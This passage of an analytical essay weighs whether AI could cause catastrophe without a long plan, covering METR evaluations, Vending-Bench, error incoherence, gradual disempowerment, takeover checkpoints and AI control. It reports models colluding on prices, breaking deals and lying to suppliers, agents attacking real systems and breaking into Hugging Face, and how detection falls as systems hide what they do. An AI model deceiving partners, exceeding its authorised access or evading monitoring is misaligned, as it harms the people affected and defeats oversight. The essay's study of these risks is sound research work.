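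METR's November update included similar tasks, such as designing new evaluations of AI systems. METR's staff considered none of the models' designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But they are improving at this kind of work too. METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as borderline above its bar for designing evaluations, while models from a year earlier were clearly below it.

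Training may explain why judgment lags behind. Developers can automatically reward a model for code that passes its tests, but it may take months to find out whether a new research direction was a good choice. This explanation gives no reason to think that judgment requires consciousness or anything else that language models permanently lack. It suggests that models may be slow to learn judgment wherever good feedback is rare, and nobody has a large collection of successful plans against a society to train them on.

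### A year in charge of a vending machine

Simulated businesses test whether an agent can keep track of many small matters over a long period. In Vending-Bench, which the AI safety company Andon Labs introduced in 2025, an agent runs a vending machine by ordering stock, setting prices and paying a daily fee, none of which is difficult on its own. The early models often misread delivery dates, forgot orders or went off on long digressions from which they rarely recovered. In one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrongly decided that its business had closed, so it mistook the usual $2 daily fee for a crime and tried to report it to the FBI.

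Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a harder version that lasts a simulated year and takes many millions of tokens. Suppliers may try to cheat the agent, and deliveries may be late. Current models can stay in business for the whole year, and their worst behavior is now very different. In July 2026, Andon Labs had Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 run competing machines on a busy San Francisco street and e-mail each other under pseudonyms. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that the models began coordinating their prices. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182. Retail Systems' *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* (2026) adds that Opus 5 broke 11 agreements, far more than its rivals, and lied to suppliers.

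An agent that agrees on a price with its competitors and secretly undercuts them has to keep track of what it promised, what it charges and what the others believe. This misconduct is more coherent than reporting a $2 fee to the FBI. The models might have behaved better in a real business, since they may have detected that no real money was at stake.

Mistakes are also easier to recover from in the simulation than they might be in a dangerous plan. An agent that orders too many crisps one day loses a few dollars and can do better the next. Its success depends on the average quality of hundreds of decisions, so the formula (1 − *e*)ⁿ doesn't apply. The formula fits a dangerous plan much better if one mistake could reveal the plan to people who would shut the agent down.

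### Consistent and random failure

The models in the vending competition kept undercutting each other on purpose, while the earlier model's report to the FBI furthered no goal at all. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, propose a way to measure the difference. They run a model on the same task at least 30 times and divide its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

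Hägele and colleagues define incoherence as the share of a model's error that comes from variance rather than bias. Bias is how far the model's average result is from the right one, and variance is how much its results differ from each other. If a model books the same wrong hotel every time, its error is all bias, but if it books a different wrong hotel each time, much of its error is variance.

The researchers tested models from 2025, including Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini, on science questions, programming tasks and questions about safety. The longer a model reasoned or acted, the larger the random share of its errors became. Harder tasks take longer, but that doesn't fully explain the trend, because longer attempts at the same task were also more incoherent, though about equally successful.

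Larger Qwen3 models were more coherent than smaller ones on easy questions. On the hardest questions, incoherence stayed the same or increased with size, though this trend was noisy. The researchers also trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the networks grew, their bias shrank faster than their variance, which suggests that they learned the correct target sooner than they learned to pursue it consistently.

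Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI systems may sometimes cause something like industrial accidents, but are less likely to pursue a wrong goal consistently. If they are right, their finding supports the planning objection's conclusion that a catastrophe caused by a system acting on its own is unlikely, without relying on any claim about understanding. The risk of catastrophe would then depend more on what people connect such systems to, since a random mistake by a system controlling a power grid can do more harm than a system that consistently pursues a wrong goal while running a vending machine.

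There are good reasons to doubt that the results support this conclusion. Incoherence is the share of a model's error that is random, not the amount of error. Suppose an old model has a total error of 40%, half of it random, and a new one has a total error of 2%, nine tenths of it random. The new model is more incoherent by this definition, but its random error has fallen from 20% to 1.8%, so it would stick to a long plan much better.

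Bias is also a poor measure of whether a model is pursuing a wrong goal. For a single test that a model passes with probability *p*, the total error is 1 − *p*, which divides into

(1 − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*).

The random share of a model's error is therefore exactly *p*, its success rate. A model that fails every time counts as perfectly coherent, even if it fails only because the task is too hard. GPT-5 always succeeded on some METR tasks, always failed on others, and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeded half the time on the mixed tasks, only a sixth of its total error was random. The rest was consistent, and most of that was probably due to inability rather than the pursuit of a goal.

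AI agents are most likely to pursue a wrong goal consistently when developers reward the wrong thing. Hägele and colleagues chose tasks where they thought this wasn't a significant problem. They accept that when developers specify the goal badly, bias toward a wrong goal could come to dominate as models become more capable. Claude Mythos 5's attacks on real systems during security tests are probably a failure of this kind, since its errors over many hours consistently favored continuing the task.

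Random errors are also easier to remove than consistent ones. Hägele and colleagues averaged several answers to the same question and found that variance fell in proportion to the number of answers, while bias stayed the same. An agent can't usually repeat a real action and average the results, but it can compare several proposals before it acts and choose by majority vote. If three independent copies of an agent each have a 1% chance of wrongly proposing to delete a database, the chance that at least two do so is only about 0.03%. If all three share a misreading, they will agree, and voting won't catch the error. A system with a harmful goal could also use voting to remove random mistakes from its own plan.

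## How much understanding a catastrophe would take

An agent that can't stick to a long plan can still contribute to a catastrophe if people do the planning, or if the catastrophe needs no plan. In a failure-mode analysis, Sienicki and Sienicki trace how AI could lead to disaster and which barriers would have to fail along the way. They note that a system with little autonomy could help a malicious user, and that a single action could have huge consequences. How much the AI must understand depends on how much of the work is left to it.

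| Route to catastrophe | What the AI itself must do | What people supply | Understanding the AI needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| People use it as a weapon | Provide a skill or an amount of work that the attackers lack | The aim, the plan and the other steps | Functional, within one subject |
| Institutions give it authority it cannot handle | Produce a wrong output | The power to do harm, and their trust | None |
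| Many systems gradually displace human control | Do most jobs better or more cheaply than people | The decisions to adopt it | Functional, about each job but not the combined effect |
| One system or group of systems takes over | Gain power and keep it while people resist | Very little | Functional, and very broad |

None of these routes requires conscious understanding, because each depends only on what the systems do.

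### A weapon in human hands

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2022 demonstration that a system built to design medicines could easily be turned to designing poisons. The system produced thousands of possible chemical weapons, some potentially deadlier than any known. Such a system needs a narrow functional understanding, enough to predict how harmful an unfamiliar molecule would be, but it doesn't need any idea of what a weapon is. To carry out an attack, people would still have to make a substance and use it without getting caught.

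Even partial help could greatly increase the number of people capable of an attack. Suppose an attack takes five skills, and one in 100 of the people who want to carry it out has each skill, independently of the others. Only one in 10 billion has all five. If AI supplies two of the skills, one in a million has the other three, so 10,000 times as many people could carry out the attack. The real increase would be smaller, because skills tend to go together and groups can pool them. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that any claim about such help needs a comparison with what the same people could do without it.

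Better understanding could make AI safer here, since a model can refuse to take part in an attack only if it recognizes the attack. The spies who lied to Claude Code evidently knew this. Better understanding would also make the model more useful to anyone who got past its refusals.

### The false alarm of 1983

Dennett warned about giving machines authority far beyond their competence, a route to catastrophe that requires even less of the machine. Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet computer signalled that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, a lieutenant colonel, was on duty in the bunker near Moscow that received warnings from the country's new early-warning satellites. Relations with the United States were very tense because a Soviet fighter had shot down a South Korean airliner with 269 people on board less than four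 weeks earlier. Petrov had to report to his superiors, who would have had only minutes to decide how to respond. He told them it was a false alarm, though he couldn't be sure. The satellites had apparently registered sunlight reflected from high clouds as the flames of rocket engines.

Petrov later said that he expected a real first strike to involve hundreds of missiles, since five would leave the United States open to a devastating reply. He also distrusted the satellite system because it was new, and ground radar had not confirmed the launches.

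The odds that an attack was under way were

(chance of an attack that night × chance that an attack would look like this) / (chance of a false alarm like this).

Suppose an attack had a chance of one in 100,000 on any given night, and the system produced a false alarm like this on one night in 1,000. If every attack would appear as five missiles, the odds that the alarm was real were 1 to 100. If only 1% of attacks would begin with so few, the odds were 1 to 10,000. These numbers are invented, but they show how much it mattered that Petrov knew something about how a nuclear war would probably start. The computer's program contained no such information.

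The computer had no understanding in any of the three senses. Petrov had functional understanding of the war and the machine, and presumably some reflective understanding of the consequences of a mistake. Nobody knows what the Soviet leaders would have done if he had confirmed the warning, so we can't be certain that he prevented a war. But if engineers had connected the alarm directly to the missiles, sunlight on clouds would have launched them.

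An automatic launch system would be a problem for the planning objection because it could cause a catastrophe in one step, without a long plan. Defenders of the objection could reply that the people who built the system had already taken the other steps, much as human bodies supply everything a virus needs. That seems fair, but the objection then applies only to catastrophes that people haven't already made easy.

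Organizations can make a catastrophe easy without anyone intending to. Sienicki and Sienicki draw on the sociologist Charles Perrow's account of "normal accidents", in which the parts of a complicated system affect each other so quickly and closely that checking each part separately can't prevent a disaster. When developers, managers, operators and regulators share responsibility, each may assume that someone else has checked. Sharing responsibility can also help if one of them can stop the process, as Petrov could by calling the warning false.

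A language model could make some of the judgments Petrov made, as well as do the satellites' work. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three language models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. The models reasoned in detail about what their opponents believed and how to deceive them, but at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, and no model surrendered. These models had much more functional understanding of strategy than the 1983 computer, and it didn't make them cautious. Nobody could die in these games, however, so the result is weak evidence of how the models would advise a real government.

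### Losing control without a plan

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that humanity could permanently lose control even if no AI system ever seeks power. Their argument has six steps:

1. Economies, states and cultures broadly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees that they always will.
2. People keep them that way partly through deliberate choices, such as voting and deciding what to buy, and partly because these institutions can't function without human work and thought.
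3. If AI replaces that work and thought, people lose much of both kinds of influence.
4. Where these institutions already reward things that are bad for people, AI systems may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. Problems in one institution spread to others. For example, a company can use its wealth to influence the law, and then use the law to get richer.
6. If all of them drift far enough, people can no longer command resources or affect what happens, and may not even be able to survive.

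Buying a cup of coffee illustrates the first three steps. Customers can buy coffee because farmers, shippers and baristas want to earn money, and most customers have money because they work too. In the United States, about 60% of national income goes to labor, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. If AI did nearly all the work, income would no longer go mainly to workers, and companies would have less reason to produce what workers want. A government funded by taxes from AI companies would similarly have less reason to listen to its citizens.

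In the milder version of this future, people stay wealthy through investments or government payments but gradually lose their say in how the economy develops. In the harsher version, AI companies outbid people for land and energy until people can't afford necessities.

Each AI system would have to understand its own job, often very well. Kulveit and colleagues observe that a calculator needs a person who knows when arithmetic is useful, whereas AI can increasingly judge that itself. But no system would have to foresee the overall result or want it. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control as unintentional, with many agents involved and no single one to blame. People could therefore lose control even if the planning objection were true of every AI system.

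*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes scenarios like this for assuming that AI keeps improving without interruption while people lose power. The assumption is questionable, because AI companies need chips, electricity, paying customers and political permission. If millions of people lost their jobs, they would buy less, and they could vote for restrictions while their votes still counted. Kulveit and colleagues anticipate part of this objection. They expect companies to use their growing wealth to shape policy and public opinion, which would weaken resistance just as people came to need it. The outcome depends on whether companies gain that influence before people restrict them, and the six steps don't establish which would happen first.

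The last step also needs more support than the others. As Sienicki and Sienicki point out, people often delegate decisions and later take them back, so anyone arguing that a loss of control would be permanent has to explain why people couldn't take them back this time.

The philosopher Gus Skorburg considers a slow loss more worrying than a sudden takeover. Skorburg (2026) argues in *Will AI Harm Us?* that today's agents are far more capable than they are reliable, and that this gap protects us against a takeover for now. Waymo made its driverless taxis reliable by starting in suburbs with new roads, a simple grid and sunny weather. Likewise, making agents reliable will probably require people to reorganize their work around what AI can handle, which would make AI harder to remove later.

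### Taking over against resistance

The planning objection is most convincing when applied to a takeover. Sienicki and Sienicki list five properties that would help a system cause a catastrophe by itself: capability, autonomy, access to the outside world, persistence over time, and strategic competence, by which they mean the ability to predict how others will respond and to change plans when they do. A system can do serious damage even if it lacks some of these properties, but it's hard to see how it could defeat a society that resists without strategic competence.

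Human writing describes many coups and conquests, but these are a poor guide for an AI system because the people who carried them out could not be copied or switched off. The system's opponents would also learn from each of its moves, so a method might work once and then fail. Since memorized answers and trial and error would achieve little, the system would need functional understanding of machines, institutions and people, including what those people suspect about it. Müller and Cannon's dilemma concerns whether it would also need reflective understanding.

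A system might make up for some poor predictions with speed, many copies of itself, or human allies who expect to benefit. A rich and well-armed system could survive mistakes that would ruin a weak one. A system with these advantages would still need foresight, but it is harder to say how much.

### What an argument for catastrophe must establish

Evidence that AI can do something dangerous is only the beginning of an argument that it could end humanity's future. Sienicki and Sienicki divide a typical route of this kind into stages:

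1. A process involving AI becomes dangerous.
2. It has serious effects in the real world.
3. The effects spread widely.
4. People fail to stop them.
5. A catastrophe strikes civilization as a whole.
6. Efforts to protect what is left, or to recover, also fail.

Each stage needs its own evidence. For example, Claude Mythos 5 reached the second stage at most when it attacked real organizations during a security test. The order can vary, and some stages may happen together.

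Let *p* be the probability that AI contributes to a civilization-wide catastrophe, and *Q* the probability that, if this happens, humanity avoids every permanent outcome. Sienicki and Sienicki count three such outcomes: extinction, a collapse from which civilization can't recover, and a permanent loss of human influence. Let *g* be the probability that one of these comes about without any such catastrophe. The total probability of a permanent outcome is then

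*p*(1 − *Q*) + *g*.

If *p* is 10% and *Q* is 90%, the first term is only 1%. Someone can therefore expect terrible accidents and still consider extinction very unlikely, especially since people live all over the world and some depend little on modern infrastructure. But an estimate based only on sudden disasters leaves out *g*, which includes the slow process Kulveit and colleagues describe.

The division into stages exposes gaps in many stories about AI takeover. It is less useful for measuring the risk, because nobody can run an experiment on the last few stages. The lack of direct evidence for those stages is therefore only weak evidence that they won't happen.

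### Whether warnings would leave time to intervene

Many skeptics think people would notice the danger and stop it at the fourth stage or earlier. Swoboda and colleagues call this the checkpoints argument and reconstruct it from remarks in popular media:

1. A superintelligent AI could threaten humanity only after several checkpoints.
2. These include building it, giving up control of the resources it needs, automating the whole economy, giving it access to weapons of mass destruction, and failing to switch it off.
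3. At every checkpoint, people have an opportunity to intervene.
4. Therefore, people can prevent the threat by making the right decisions.

Steven Pinker's advice about a malevolent, tamperproof "Doomsday Computer" was "don't build one". Others have argued that even a superintelligent machine would want to preserve us, because it would need us for electricity and chips as we need plants for oxygen.

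Swoboda and colleagues reply that the later checkpoints offer little protection. By definition, a superintelligent system is far better than people at persuasion and planning, so it could make money, break into weapons systems and copy itself before anyone tried to switch it off. The checkpoint before anyone builds such a system is more promising, but it works only if people recognize what they are about to build and agree not to build it. New abilities in AI models are hard to predict, and companies have commercial reasons to play down the risks. No leading AI company joined the six-month pause that an open letter called for in 2023.

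The reply about the later checkpoints is strong when applied to a superintelligent system, but it applies much less to the weaker systems that are likely to come first. These may misbehave in ways that people notice, and there is some evidence that people respond. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) reports that after the incidents of that summer, both OpenAI and Anthropic said they had slowed part of their training to improve safety.

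Warnings become rarer as systems get better at hiding what they do. If people detect each dangerous attempt with probability *d*, independently, the average number they catch before one escapes them is

*d* / (1 − *d*).

A company with a 99% detection rate gets 99 warnings on average before its first miss, compared with nine at 90% and one at 50%. A company that waits for a clear pattern may never see one if its models improve faster than its monitoring. Gradual loss of control may give even less warning, because an economy can become almost fully automated without anyone deciding that it should.

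### METR's review of Anthropic's models

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) assesses the risk that its models might act against their makers' intentions in high-stakes settings. It first claims that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to do harm unnoticed. A blog post about the report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that Anthropic raised its rating of this risk from "very low" to "low".

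In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), writing for METR, tentatively agreed that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned Anthropic models was low as of July. They agreed mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because Anthropic's safeguards or training had made them safe. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly brief and relied entirely on the internal version of Anthropic's report.

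This is close to a practical version of the planning objection. The models were probably safe because they weren't yet good enough to cause a catastrophe, which is different from saying that they never could be. Let *t* be the probability that a model attempts something catastrophic, and *s* the probability that it succeeds if it tries. The risk is

*ts*.

If *t* is 1% and *s* is 0.1%, the risk is one in 100,000. If better abilities raise *s* to 10%, the risk becomes one in 1,000, even though the model is no more likely to try. To keep the risk where it was, developers would have to make attempts 100 times rarer or find safeguards that stop 99% of the attempts that would otherwise succeed.

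METR's measurements of task length suggest that AI competence is growing quickly. Anthropic's report lists the possibility that dangerous abilities or tendencies could change suddenly as models get larger. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covers the danger that AI could speed up AI research. METR agrees that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

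AI systems' limited abilities now provide some reassurance. Better evidence about whether a system might try to undermine human control could replace that reassurance, but such evidence is scarce. Cotra writes that there is no settled way to measure this. Companies report results on alignment tests, but their training may have just taught the models to pass those tests. Cotra therefore thinks it is hard to put a confident limit on the risk even for the next few months.

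### Controlling what AI is allowed to do

The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan think that what people let models do matters more than what the models want or understand. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (2026), they argue that further investment in control, meaning security measures that limit what agents can do, is likely to achieve more than further investment in alignment. They say known control methods would have prevented OpenAI's agents from breaking into Hugging Face. They also want AI companies to be liable for what their agents do and to meet standards for how they run themselves.

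They also reject the idea that an agent out of human control is automatically a catastrophe. They think people should identify the specific ways such an agent could do harm, such as cyber attacks, biological weapons and military AI, and build defenses against each. They see the incidents of 2026 as support for their expectation of gradual change, because the agents' misbehavior became public while the agents were still bad at covering their tracks and far from causing serious harm. The incidents are good evidence about those agents but less reassuring about future ones, since an agent capable of a takeover would have to be good at covering its tracks.

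Kapoor and Narayanan admit that they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and that they underestimated how fast AI could improve at cyber attacks. They also paid too little attention to accidents during development and testing, before a company releases a model. They don't consider control a solved problem, and are only cautiously optimistic that it can keep up with more capable agents.

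Limits on what AI may do are most obviously useful against misplaced authority. A rule that no machine can launch a missile without a person's decision works however little the machine understands, as long as the person has the time and confidence to disagree with it. Such limits do less against people who run freely available models on their own computers, where no company can supervise them. They are also hard to maintain against gradual loss of control. If a company that checks its AI's decisions loses customers to one that doesn't, its managers may keep the power to intervene but find that using it loses them too much business.
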